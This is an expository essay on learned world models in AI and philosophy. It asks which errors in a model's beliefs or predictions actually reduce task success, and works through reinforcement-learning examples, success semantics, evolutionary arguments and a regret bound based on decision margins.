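# Which errors in a learned world model matter for task success

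## What is a learned world model, and what counts as an error in it?

A world model is what a system has learned about the states of its environment and how actions change them. The idea predates artificial intelligence. In 1943, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives before acting (*‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, Quanta Magazine). Researchers now apply the term to robot controllers, game players, video generators and language models.

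No learned world model is wholly correct. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources, and such compression discards information. Yet systems with incomplete and partly false models often do their tasks well. This raises the question of how much of a model can be false before the system fails or incurs serious penalties, and whether anyone can tell the harmful errors from the harmless ones before they do damage. Philosophers have long disputed the more general question of whether an action needs true beliefs to succeed. Most of the vocabulary for stating the question precisely comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards.

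### The basic terms in one household case

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is in the living room and has to clean the bedroom. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position, its battery charge and which doors are open. An *action* is something the robot can do in one step, such as driving forward or turning. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state s′ for a given state s and action a, written P(s′ | s, a). For example, there might be a 5% chance that the robot's wheels catch in the fringe when it drives onto the rug. The *reward* is a number that scores each step or outcome, such as 20 points for a clean bedroom and minus 1 for every minute on the way. A penalty is a negative reward.

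The robot can reach the bedroom by two routes. Crossing the rug takes 2 minutes, but a snag adds 20 minutes until someone frees the wheels. Going through the kitchen always takes 5 minutes. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. The *return* is the total reward, including penalties, that the robot collects over the task. The *planner* is the procedure that uses the world model to choose actions, here by predicting each route's return and taking the route with the higher one. With a reward of 20 for completing the task, a penalty of 1 per minute and a 5% chance of a snag, the average return is 20 − 2 − (0.05 × 20) = 17 for the rug and 20 − 5 = 15 for the kitchen. *Regret* is the return lost compared with the best available policy, so a robot that always takes the kitchen has an expected regret of 2. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the planner looks ahead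 or the task counts rewards. A planner with a horizon of two one-minute steps would not predict that the kitchen route reaches the bedroom.

Textbooks add some refinements. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step t onwards as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. When the length of the task is fixed and known, γ can be 1, and the return is then a plain sum. Murphy describes regret as a difference from some reference policy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the optimal expected return as the reference and subtracts the actual return from it, which makes minimising regret the same thing as maximising return.

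The robot rarely observes the whole state. Its camera shows a door, but several doors in the house look alike, so the robot has to keep an estimate of where it is. Murphy calls this estimate the belief state. In its full form, it gives a probability for every possible state, given everything the robot has observed and done so far. The robot can be wrong about the current state as well as about what will happen next. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction, dividing world modelling into encoding the present and extrapolating to the future. An agent that encodes two different colours identically, for example, makes an error in encoding the present, before it predicts anything.

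### Three things called a world model

The Shanghai team reports that researchers don't agree on what a world model fundamentally is. Much of the confusion goes away once we identify which object each researcher is studying, because errors take a different form in each object.

In model-based reinforcement learning, the world model is usually a trained predictor. The planner proposes an action, the predictor supplies the likely next state, and the planner repeats this over many candidate sequences before it picks one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model in a way that fits this use, as any approximation P̂ of the environment's true transition probabilities P with a bounded error, |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε. The definition does not require a separate component, so a network could encode the same probabilities inside its policy.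 An error in a predictor is a wrong probability. If a robot vacuum's predictor puts the chance of a snag at 0.20 and the true chance is 0.05, the error is 0.15. Finding out which figure is right requires measuring how often snags occur over many crossings, because a single snag is possible under either.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often use "world model" more narrowly, to mean a representation of the current state. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a robot vacuum steered by a neural network. Under their definition, the network contains a world model if some simple function of the network's internal activity yields the robot's position on a floor plan. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions, which are central to Richens and colleagues' definition.

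The standard example of a state representation is OthelloGPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), its training data consisted of 20 million games written as lists of moves ("D3", "E3" and so on), with no rules and no hint that a board exists. Researchers still recovered the board using a probe, a small model trained to read specific information from a network's internal activations. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained probes to label each square as mine, yours or empty from the viewpoint of the player to move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that such probes are over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards.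 For chess, the probes in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) assign each of the 64 squares one of 13 labels, either blank or one of the twelve kinds of piece. An error in a representation like this is a wrong state, such as a bishop on a square that is actually empty or, in a network that gives street directions, a junction where the city has none.

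When a probe gives a wrong reading, the error may be in the probe rather than in the network's representation. A network can also contain a representation that its output does not depend on. Li and colleagues therefore ask for a causal test, in which the experimenter alters the internal activity and checks whether the output changes to match. An error in a representation that no later part of the network uses does not affect task success, however large it is.

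People also speak of what a language model believes about the world. The usual working definition of such a belief is behavioural. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in saying that a language model behaviourally believes P if it consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when asked directly. An error is then a false belief, for example that the last train leaves at 23:40 when it leaves at 23:10. *Are language models rational?* (2024) holds that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a belief that is not true is defective for that reason alone. This standard is stricter than usefulness, because the belief about the train is defective even if nobody travels that night.

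Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for counting an internal representation as belief-like. A more practical approach is to test whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what the model will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tried this in kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. The probabilities that models stated in words were relatively good measures of belief, especially for the more capable models.

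We use *misbelief* to mean any false content of these kinds, whether a wrong probability, a wrong state or a wrong fact, without implying that the model has a mind.

### The size of an error and its cost

Researchers usually grade a predictor by its average prediction error. They run it on many states and actions, compare each prediction with what happened, and average the differences. This measures how large the errors are, but larger errors don't necessarily cause a greater loss of return. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that training drives the predictor towards low error whatever the task, and drives the policy towards high reward on the task.

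*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) showed that a learned predictor can become much worse for a task without scoring worse on likelihood, the usual measure of its quality. Likelihood is the probability that the predictor gives to transitions observed in the real system. The task was cart-pole, in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Lambert and colleagues started with a predictor that earned a reward of 176, then adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly.

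The researchers deliberately searched for a bad case, so their result shows that such predictors exist but not how often ordinary training produces them. They also compared 1,000 cart-pole predictors from ordinary training. Predictors that assigned higher likelihood to data from expert runs tended to yield higher reward, but this relation broke down as the data covered more of the possible states.

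### Harmless and harmful errors

An error is *harmful* if correcting it would raise the expected return on at least one of the stated tasks with the stated planner, and *harmless* otherwise.

If the vacuum's predictor puts the chance of a snag at 0.10 instead of 0.05, the predicted return from the rug drops to 16. That still beats the kitchen's 15, so the vacuum correctly takes the rug, and fixing the error would change nothing. If the predictor puts the chance at 0.20, the predicted return from the rug drops to 14, so the vacuum goes through the kitchen and loses 2 points on average. Fixing the error would recover those points.

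The definition has to mention tasks because an error that is harmless in one task can reduce success in another. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. The state also includes a colour, fixed for each run, that is irrelevant to the task. They compared a model with noise in its colour predictions to one with equal noise in its predictions of a second irrelevant feature. With either model, the agent reached the goal in 97% of runs, as often as with an error-free model. They then changed the task so that the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard that ended the run with a penalty. Success fell to 82% with the colour-noise model but stayed at 97% with the other, even though the colour-noise model had a slightly smaller average error.

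The definition also has to include the planner. In the same grid, Wang and colleagues held the model fixed and varied how many steps ahead the planner searched. Small errors in task-relevant features, such as the agent's position, did not harm a shallow search, but they accumulated over imagined steps, and errors in these features did more damage the deeper the planner searched. A planner may also use features it does not need, and errors in those features can then mislead it. Wang and colleagues regard this as a defect of the planner, which seems fair, but correcting the model would still raise the return while that planner is in use, so the error counts as harmful.

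Whether an error counts as harmful also depends on the model's other errors. Suppose the vacuum's predictor again puts the chance of a snag at 0.20, and also puts the kitchen route at 9 minutes instead of 5. The predicted returns are 14 for the rug and 11 for the kitchen, so the robot takes the rug, which is the better route. If only the kitchen time is corrected, the robot switches to the kitchen and does worse. The definition therefore counts the kitchen error as harmless, and counts the rug error as harmful only once the kitchen time is correct.

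### Failing a task and paying a penalty

A system can complete its task and still cause damage on the way. Suppose a vase stands at the edge of the rug, the robot's world model has no vase in it, and breaking the vase carries a penalty of 50. The robot knocks over and breaks the vase, then cleans the bedroom, so it succeeds at the task with a return of 20 − 2 − 50 = −32. The missing vase is a harmless error if we measure only whether the bedroom is clean, but a harmful one if we measure the return. The return includes the damage only if the reward function penalizes it.

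Robotics researchers deal with this by scoring safety separately from success. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and classified each run as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. A robot that finishes its job but hits a person nearby counts as an unsafe success. Even the strongest controller had some unsafe successes, and when the weaker controllers failed, they tended to fail unsafely. The study also added up penalties for time spent close to a violation, such as moving just beyond the minimum distance allowed from a hot surface, because a run without an accident can still include a near miss.

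Counting only violations would mislead in the opposite direction. *SafeStage* (2026), another robot benchmark, points out that a policy may have a low violation rate because it rarely acts, or because it fails before reaching the dangerous part of the task. Its main measure is therefore the share of runs that succeed without violations. It reports unsafe successes separately, and the two shares add up to the ordinary success rate.

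## Does an action need true beliefs to succeed?

The definition of a harmless error assumes that a system can be wrong about something and lose nothing by it. The American pragmatists would have hesitated to accept this, because they tied a belief's meaning and truth to its practical consequences.

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Charles Sanders Peirce described a belief as a habit that guides action, and held that two beliefs that would lead to the same actions are really one belief. But he did not equate truth with usefulness, and defined the true opinion as the one on which everyone who investigates would eventually agree. William James went further in *Pragmatism* (1907), where he called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", meaning expedient in the long run and on the whole. He imagined a starving person lost in the woods who finds what looks like a cow path,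 thinks of a house at the end of it, and survives by following it. James added that the thought is useful because the house is useful, so even in his own example the belief helps because the path does lead to a house.

If we took James's formula literally, every belief that kept leading to success would be true, and it would make no sense to ask how false an agent's beliefs can be while it still succeeds. In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) list the possibility of getting things wrong among the accepted requirements for any account of mental representation.

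### Ramsey's chicken and success semantics

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, kept the link with action but did not equate truth with usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* traces the idea to his reading of Peirce and Bertrand Russell. He set it out in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), his half of a symposium with Moore. Ramsey thought truth itself needed little explanation, because saying it is true that Caesar was murdered is just saying that Caesar was murdered. The difficult question is what makes a state of mind a belief that Caesar was murdered rather than a belief about something else.

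Ramsey suggested that, for very simple beliefs, the condition under which an action is useful determines what is believed. Suppose a chicken stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. We might say that it believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, but if they are not, the chicken misses a meal. On this view, if some actions are useful when p is the case, and only then, we can call them a belief that p, and the belief is true if p. The chicken's belief is therefore true if the caterpillars are poisonous.

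Ramsey then turned to beliefs that people put into words, which interested him more. He later said that the importance of any belief lies in its causes and effects, and that we want to believe what is true because the effects of doing so are "more often satisfactory". This is a modest claim, and his successors tried to establish a stronger one.

In 1990 the philosopher Jamie Whyte extended the remark about chickens to all beliefs. On his theory, success semantics, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will fulfil the desire behind them. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, defend a version of this and stress that it has to hold whatever the desire is. Someone who believes that a flask contains water may use it to drink, to water a plant or to put out a fire. All three actions depend on the flask containing water, so that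 is the belief's truth condition.

Success semantics fits full beliefs better than degrees of belief. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the case of Ida, who believes p with strength 0.5 and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if p is false. Her action may succeed because p is false. Dokic and Engel reply that the content of a partial belief is whatever would guarantee success if she held the belief fully. This may rescue the account of content, but it doesn't explain how much harm a wrong strength does. A transition model consists of probabilities, so most of its errors are wrong strengths. Success semantics can't help decide whether the robot vacuum should put the chance of a snag at 0.05 or 0.20.

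### True beliefs that fail and false beliefs that succeed

Even a full belief that is true does not guarantee success, partly because an action usually depends on several beliefs at once. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn's complaint that someone may grasp a fact correctly and still have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that misdirects the action. Defenders of success semantics answer that we can separate the contributions of different beliefs by comparing many actions, much as we solve simultaneous equations. For example, my belief that the cookies are in the cupboard combines with one set of beliefs when I fetch them and with another when I tell a guest where to look, and the belief's content is what it contributes in every such case.

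The other reason, which is harder to deal with, is that an action can fail because of something the agent never considered. If the cupboard is locked and I have never thought about the lock, all the beliefs behind my action can be true and it will still fail. Whyte answered that every agent also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay objects that this belief is either unnecessary or empty. People often try things without being sure that they will work, so acting doesn't require it. And if we define it as whatever else has to be true for the action to succeed, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition.

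Dokic and Engel propose that a person who drinks from a glass implicitly believes that it isn't glued to the table, since the experience of lifting it would justify that belief. But *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) points out that lifting the glass justifies the belief only if the glass comes up. When the glass doesn't move, the theory has to explain the failure by a false belief, but the agent has no such justification for that belief.

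The vase missing from the robot vacuum's world model was a harmful error whether or not we call it a false belief, so a designer doesn't have to settle whether ignorance of a lock amounts to one. But the dispute has a practical lesson. González de Prado Salas shows how little we can learn about any single belief from a record of successes and failures. One example is the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Cooking pasta in the water may fail because the pasta is rotten. Using the water to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C avoids that problem, but it fails if the water is salty enough to boil at a higher temperature. Comparing the two actions rules out the condition of the pasta and the saltiness of the water as part of what the belief means. But both actions would fail at very low air pressure, and however many actions we compare, they may all depend on some further condition. This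 is one reason the theorems that derive a model's accuracy from its user's success assume success over a wide range of goals.

Actions based on false beliefs can also succeed. González de Prado Salas describes a traveller who believes that the 4 o'clock train leaves at 5, and whose watch is an hour fast. The traveller reaches the platform when the watch shows 5 and the actual time is 4, and catches the train. A traveller who corrects only the belief about the timetable arrives an hour early, and one who corrects only the watch misses the train.

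Whyte, and Dokic and Engel, reply that one action based on a false belief may succeed by luck, but all the actions that could follow from a belief will succeed only if the belief is true. If the traveller tells a friend with an accurate watch that the train leaves at 5, the friend misses it. This reply seems right. Neither false belief is harmful when the traveller only has to catch this train, but the belief about the timetable becomes harmful once the traveller also has to advise a friend.

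Blackburn's own version of success semantics treats cases like the train as accidents. He holds that a mental symbol refers to a thing if actions based on the symbol, when they succeed, typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. Truth then explains ordinary success without guaranteeing it. González de Prado Salas doubts that anyone can say which successes are ordinary without already knowing what the symbol refers to. Another problem is that errors can cancel out regularly, which makes it wrong to call the resulting successes accidents. Suppose a robot's map puts the bedroom 11 metres away when it is 10, and its distance counter reads 10% too high. The robot will stop in the right place every time until a technician fits an accurate counter, and then it will drive a metre too far.

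Nanay also drops the claim that a correct representation guarantees success, and says instead that it makes success more likely. In his weak sense, it does so as long as the agent's other beliefs don't interfere. For example, a true belief about the timetable would not help a traveller catch a train if their watch runs an hour slow. In his strong sense, a correct representation raises the chance of success regardless of what else is in the agent's mind. He claims this only for "pragmatic representations", the states that directly guide a movement, such as the location, size and weight that a person attributes to an apple while reaching for it.

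These states can be right while the person's opinion is wrong. Nanay cites an illusion in which a poker chip surrounded by smaller chips looks larger than an identical one surrounded by larger chips. People misjudge the sizes, but when they reach for a chip, the illusion hardly affects how wide they open their fingers. Some researchers have questioned the conditions of these experiments. If the result holds, it is a clear human example of an error that doesn't impair an action because the process that controls the action doesn't use it. The same misjudgement would lose the person money if they bet on which chip was bigger.

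González de Prado Salas objects that raising the chance of success is too loose a test to determine what a representation means. A frog might represent a fly at one spot and shoot its tongue there. The shot also has a fair chance of success if the fly is slightly to the right, because tongues drift and the wind blows. By Nanay's test, the frog could equally be representing the fly at that neighbouring spot. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but it helps with the question of tolerable error, because it implies that the chance of success falls gradually as the error grows, rather than depending on whether the belief is exactly true.

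An action may still need some true beliefs to succeed. According to Mellor and Bradley, in *Conditionals*, whether someone acts to get a result depends on two beliefs: that they will get it if they act, and that they won't if they don't. The action succeeds if and only if both beliefs are true. The traveller with the fast watch meets this condition. "If I get there when my watch shows 5, I will catch the train" is true, even though the traveller inferred it from two falsehoods. The robot with the bad map also meets it, since driving until the counter reads 11 does take it to the bedroom. On this view, an action needs a true belief about its outcome, but every belief behind that one can be false as long as the falsehoods cancel.

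If success determines what a belief means, it seems circular and uninformative to say that an agent succeeded because its belief was true. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* separates theories that explain truth by success from "backward-looking" theories, on which the truth of a representation depends on how it came into being. Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that theories that explain truth by success cannot explain success at all, but *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues against him that good explanations of success require such theories. Researchers who study neural networks can partly avoid the problem by measuring accuracy separately from success. For example, they can compare a probe's reading of an Othello board with the actual board, whether or not the network then makes a good prediction.

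### Why want true beliefs rather than useful ones?

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich asked why anyone should care whether their beliefs are true. He argued that a belief is a brain state, and that it is true or false only under a scheme that pairs brain states with conditions in the world. Many such schemes are possible. Our intuitions favour one because of our culture and history, and each of the others defines its own property that resembles truth. Stich saw no reason to expect that beliefs with the property we call truth would serve our goals better than beliefs with one of the rival properties.

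He also gave a simple case in which a true belief does harm. A man correctly believes that his flight leaves at a certain time, so he catches it and dies when it crashes. If he had believed that it left an hour later, he would have missed it and lived.

Success semantics contains an answer to the argument about rival schemes. If the right scheme pairs each belief with the condition under which acting on it works, the scheme's link with usefulness is not a cultural accident. The philosopher David Papineau, whom Dokic and Engel quote, concludes that truth in beliefs relevant to action will always help people to satisfy their desires. The flight example shows that "always" is too strong, but the passenger's trouble comes from what he doesn't know. If he had also known about the crash, knowing the true departure time would have done him no harm. Stich's example has the same structure as the case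 in which someone corrects the traveller's belief about the timetable but not the watch.

Another reply accepts that truth as such has no special value. Dokic and Engel describe the position of Paul Horwich, a minimalist, who thinks there is nothing more to truth than the equivalence between "p is true" and p. An agent that wants a result, and believes a certain action will bring it about, wants that belief to be true because it wants the result. The same holds for every such belief, so the agent has a general preference for true ones without having to treat truth as a further goal. Another defender of minimalism, auf der Straße (2013), states the position in the title of a paper, *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't*.

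These replies work best for an agent whose goals are many or unknown, because it is hard to choose a falsehood that will serve in place of the truth without knowing what the belief will be used for. Stich's question remains open for a system built for one fixed job. Nobody has shown that a thermostat, or a robot that only ever cleans one bedroom, would do better with true beliefs than with convenient false ones.

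The philosopher of science Catherine Elgin examined theories that people value despite knowing they are false. The ideal gas law, for example, describes gas molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract one another, although real molecules do both. In *True Enough*, a 2004 paper that she later expanded into a book, Elgin argued that such falsehoods are more than placeholders for better theories. The idealisation helps physicists understand real gases because it leaves out features that make no difference to the behaviour in question. A representation is "true enough" when its departure from the truth is negligible for the purpose at hand.

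Elgin's account of understanding, on which a falsehood is acceptable if its departure from the truth is negligible for the purpose, also applies to action. A robot that treats the floor as perfectly flat is wrong, but on most floors the error does no harm. The account also explains why the same falsehood can be acceptable in one situation and not in another. The ideal gas law predicts pressure well for a thin, warm gas but badly for one that is about to condense, because the attraction between molecules then matters. However, a designer has to know what the purpose requires before calling a departure negligible, and that is usually what the designer wants to find out.

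### Would natural selection favour accurate models?

Evolution has tested world models on a much larger scale than any laboratory, so animals may provide useful evidence. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favors perceptions that help animals survive and reproduce, and that these perceptions are generally not accurate. He compares perception to the icons on a computer's desktop, which let people use the machine by hiding its inner workings.

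In simulations that Hoffman published with Justin Mark and Brian Marion in 2010, perceivers tuned to payoff drove accurate ones to extinction. To see how this can happen, suppose that an animal needs a moderate amount of some resource, such as water, and that both too little and too much are bad. Its senses can produce only two signals. One animal receives one signal for small amounts and the other for large amounts, which is crude but accurate. Its rival receives one signal for moderate amounts and the other for both extremes. The rival can't distinguish drought from flood, but unlike the accurate animal, it can pick the good territory every time.

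In this example, the animal only decides whether to accept or reject a territory. If it could also walk uphill when there is too much water and downhill when there is too little, it would need to tell the two extremes apart, so the signal that won the competition would no longer be enough.

Worden (2024), in *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation*, builds a general argument on this kind of consideration. He starts from the choice that would give an animal the greatest possible fitness. For each available action a, given sense data d, he defines a score

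f(d, a) = Σ_s P(s | d) W(s, a)

where P(s | d) is the probability of each state of the world s given the sense data, and W(s, a) is the average fitness payoff of taking action a in that state. The animal does best by taking the action with the highest score. It does not have to calculate the scores, as long as it chooses as if it had.

An animal can sometimes act successfully with a much simpler rule and no model of its surroundings. If it has two possible actions and its sense data consist of a single number, it can compare the number with a few thresholds. Worden thinks Hoffman's main examples are of this sort. They include a jewel beetle choosing a mate, a herring gull chick choosing what to feed from and a frog that eats only moving things. In each case the animal chooses among a few alternatives.

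An animal is more likely to need true beliefs about a fact when many kinds of action depend on it. Its location, for example, affects whether it should hide or flee and which way it should walk to get home. Even the yes-or-no choice of whether to sleep may depend on whether it is in its burrow or near a place where it has seen predators. Worden considers it very unlikely that a good short cut exists for every one of these choices. Once an animal has to build a map for one of them, it can use the map for the rest.

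The equation also shows why such a map can't depart far from reality. If an animal mistakes one bare hillside for another, and every action it could take would work equally well on both, the mistake changes no score and therefore no choice. But if the animal has to walk home, which means going north from one hillside and south from the other, the mistake leaves it out in the open overnight. Each new kind of action makes more errors matter, until few large errors are harmless. Worden adds that places and objects have obeyed the same geometry and physics for as long as animals have existed, so he expects brains to reflect those regularities very precisely.

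For actions that vary by degrees, such as how hard to push or how far to reach, he assumes that the payoff near the best action falls with the square of the error:

W = W₀ − c (y − y_fit)²

Here y is the action taken, y_fit is the best action, W₀ is its payoff, and c is a positive constant. Under this assumption, an error half as large lowers the payoff by a quarter as much. A slightly wrong map is therefore nearly as good as a perfect one, while a badly wrong one is much worse.

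Worden's argument is theoretical, without measurements. It covers only an animal's map of its territory and its sense of the space immediately around it, so it leaves open whether animals perceive colour, taste or the attractiveness of a mate accurately. It shows that an animal has to choose as if it had a model, but the conclusion that the animal actually has one depends on the judgement that there are few short cuts to the same choices. Within those limits, it seems a better guide to general-purpose systems than Hoffman's simulations. The simulations show that less accurate perception can have an advantage when there is one decision to make, and Worden gives a reason to expect that advantage to shrink as the number of decisions grows. Still, in Worden's equation accuracy is an advantage only for differences that affect some payoff, so in a sense Hoffman is right that selection never favours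 truth for its own sake.

Particular false beliefs may still help the people who hold them. Papineau's example, which Dokic and Engel report, is the belief that one will not be injured in a coming fight, which may be false but gets people to fight effectively. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how many human misbeliefs help in this way. They distinguished misbeliefs that come from a breakdown in the process that forms beliefs, such as the delusion that an impostor has replaced one's spouse, from those that arise when the process works normally on incomplete or misleading information. Most of the second kind are also faults, though forgivable ones, because no practical design could avoid them all.

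McKay and Dennett then looked for misbeliefs that evolution might have favoured for their own effects, and they set three strict conditions. The benefit must be systematic, which excludes the lucky traveller. It must come from the false belief itself, not from another product of the same biased process. And it must be a benefit that acting cautiously would not provide equally well. A person can jump back from a stick without believing it is a snake, because a needless jump does less harm than a snake bite.

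Of the candidates McKay and Dennett examined, only positive illusions met the conditions. These are people's mildly inflated opinions of their own qualities, their control over events and their prospects. The philosopher Owen Flanagan disputed even this exception in a commentary published alongside the paper, arguing that some of these illusions are "can do" attitudes, not false beliefs. If McKay and Dennett are right, positive illusions, unlike the errors in a map, help by changing the believer's effort or mood. A planner that only reads probabilities from its world model has no obvious counterpart to that.

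### Mirrors and maps

Researchers who study artificial neural networks now have the same disagreement. Networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations, which also resemble activity in the human brain. One explanation, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that capable systems converge on the same representation because they are all recovering the structure of the same world. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) calls this the view of world models as mirrors of nature. On this view, a system that departs from the common representation has not finished learning.

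Bosch and colleagues prefer to see world models as maps for action. An organism's "Umwelt" is the world as that organism perceives it, according to what matters to it. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and what it can do about it, but doesn't need to simulate every particle. A bee sees ultraviolet light, which reveals patterns on flowers, but not red. On this view, two systems develop similar representations when they face similar demands. They can differ elsewhere without either being defective, much as a network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to detect tumours respond to different image features.

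Bosch and colleagues review evidence of systematic differences between species, between individual people, and between people and networks. Many image-recognition networks, for example, rely on texture where people rely more on overall shape. We would not expect such differences to follow a pattern if they were all random shortfalls from one ideal, so the evidence counts against the strongest version of the mirror view. It doesn't prove the pragmatist view, which they recommend mainly because it suits the way neuroscientists already work. They also accept that some representations, such as those of solid objects that block the way, may be common to all animals.

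Much of this evidence concerns what a system leaves out, which is different from what it gets wrong. A bee that cannot see red need not have any false belief about red. A tiger that is wrong about which bush its prey is behind goes hungry, and that counts as an error whether we think of world models as mirrors or as maps. The two views differ on whether errors that affect no task are unfinished learning, as the mirror view holds, or may not need fixing at all.

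Neither view gives a number for how much error an agent can tolerate, and nor do the older accounts. Ramsey and Whyte treat a belief as either true or false, never as slightly off. Elgin says the limit depends on the purpose. Worden's formula for graded actions comes closest, because anyone who knew the constant c could calculate how much an error of a given size would reduce the payoff. He says researchers could in principle estimate such payoffs by observing what animals do in the wild and how well they survive, but he gives no value for any animal or action.

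## When does a false belief change a choice, and what does it cost?

If we know the true value of each action, we can calculate how much error is tolerable for a single decision. Suppose a courier robot can reach a customer by a bridge or by a tunnel. It delivers the parcel with probability 0.90 by the bridge and 0.80 by the tunnel. A delivery is worth 1, so the expected values are 0.90 and 0.80. The planner takes the route with the higher value in the world model.

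If the model estimates the chance of delivery by the bridge at 0.82, which is 0.08 too low, the robot still chooses the bridge over the tunnel and loses no deliveries. If the model has the bridge right but estimates the tunnel at 0.91, the robot takes the tunnel and delivers about 80 parcels per 100 trips instead of 90.

The 0.10 difference between the routes is the *decision margin*, the gap in true expected value between the best action and the next best. An error changes the choice only if it exceeds the margin. The robot then loses exactly the margin, so it loses 0.10 whether the model's estimate for the tunnel is 0.91 or 0.99.

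### The regret rule for one decision

The same reasoning gives a limit on regret for any number of actions. Write Q(a) for the true expected value of action a and Q̂(a) for the value that the model predicts. Let a* be the best action and b the one the planner chooses. The regret is then

Q(a*) − Q(b) = [Q(a*) − Q̂(a*)] + [Q̂(a*) − Q̂(b)] + [Q̂(b) − Q(b)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because the planner chose b as the action with the highest predicted value. The regret is therefore at most the error in the value of the best action plus the error in the value of the chosen one. Errors about other actions don't affect this bound. When the model predicted a value of 0.91 for the tunnel, the two errors were 0 and 0.11, and the regret was 0.10, less than their sum of 0.11.

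The direction of an error matters too. The first bracket is positive only if the model underrates the best action, and the last is positive only if it overrates the chosen one. A model that puts the bridge at 0.99 and the tunnel at 0.60 is badly wrong about both, but its errors widen the estimated gap between the routes, so they can't change the planner's choice.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Dual-Frontier* that any general rule must include both errors. In their example, two actions have true rewards of 2β and 0, but the model predicts β for both, and the planner breaks the tie by choosing the worse action. If the courier's model put both routes at 0.85, each value would be off by 0.05, and the robot would lose 0.10, the sum of the two errors, by taking the tunnel.

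A tiny error in the predicted values can therefore cause only a small loss in a single decision. If the tunnel's true value were 0.899 and the model predicted 0.901, the error of 0.002 would reverse the robot's choice, but the robot would lose only 0.001 per trip.

All this assumes that the planner takes the action with the highest predicted value. Zhu and colleagues describe a planner that doesn't. It has three actions, with true rewards of 0, 0 and c. It takes the second action if the model predicts any positive reward for the first, and the third otherwise. If the model wrongly predicts even a tiny positive reward for the first action, the planner gets 0 instead of c. The regret rule doesn't hold for this contrived planner.

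Reinforcement-learning researchers call the decision margin the action gap. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) gives a corresponding limit that holds across a whole set of situations. If every action's score is off by at most L, the choice can change only where the gap is at most 2L. A designer who knows that the courier's scores are accurate to within 0.04 can ignore this choice and check only those with a gap of at most 0.08.

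According to *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014), an agent is less likely to confuse two actions when the gap between their values is larger, but it loses more if it does. Intermediate gaps do the most damage, and *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) puts these at about the size of the estimation error. As an example, suppose the error in the model's estimate of the difference between two routes is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10.

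| True margin | Chance of the wrong choice | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 0.005 |
| 0.075 | 23% | 0.017 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 0.016 |
| 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |

The average loss is at most about a sixth of the typical error. A large margin gives less protection when a plan has many steps, because errors about later states can build up in the predicted value of the first action.

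### A tiny error that matters and a total error that doesn't

The regret rule counts errors in value, but researchers usually grade the transition model itself, for example by *total variation*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they have no outcome in common. Zhu and colleagues use two small constructions to prove that total variation can't show whether a decision is sound.

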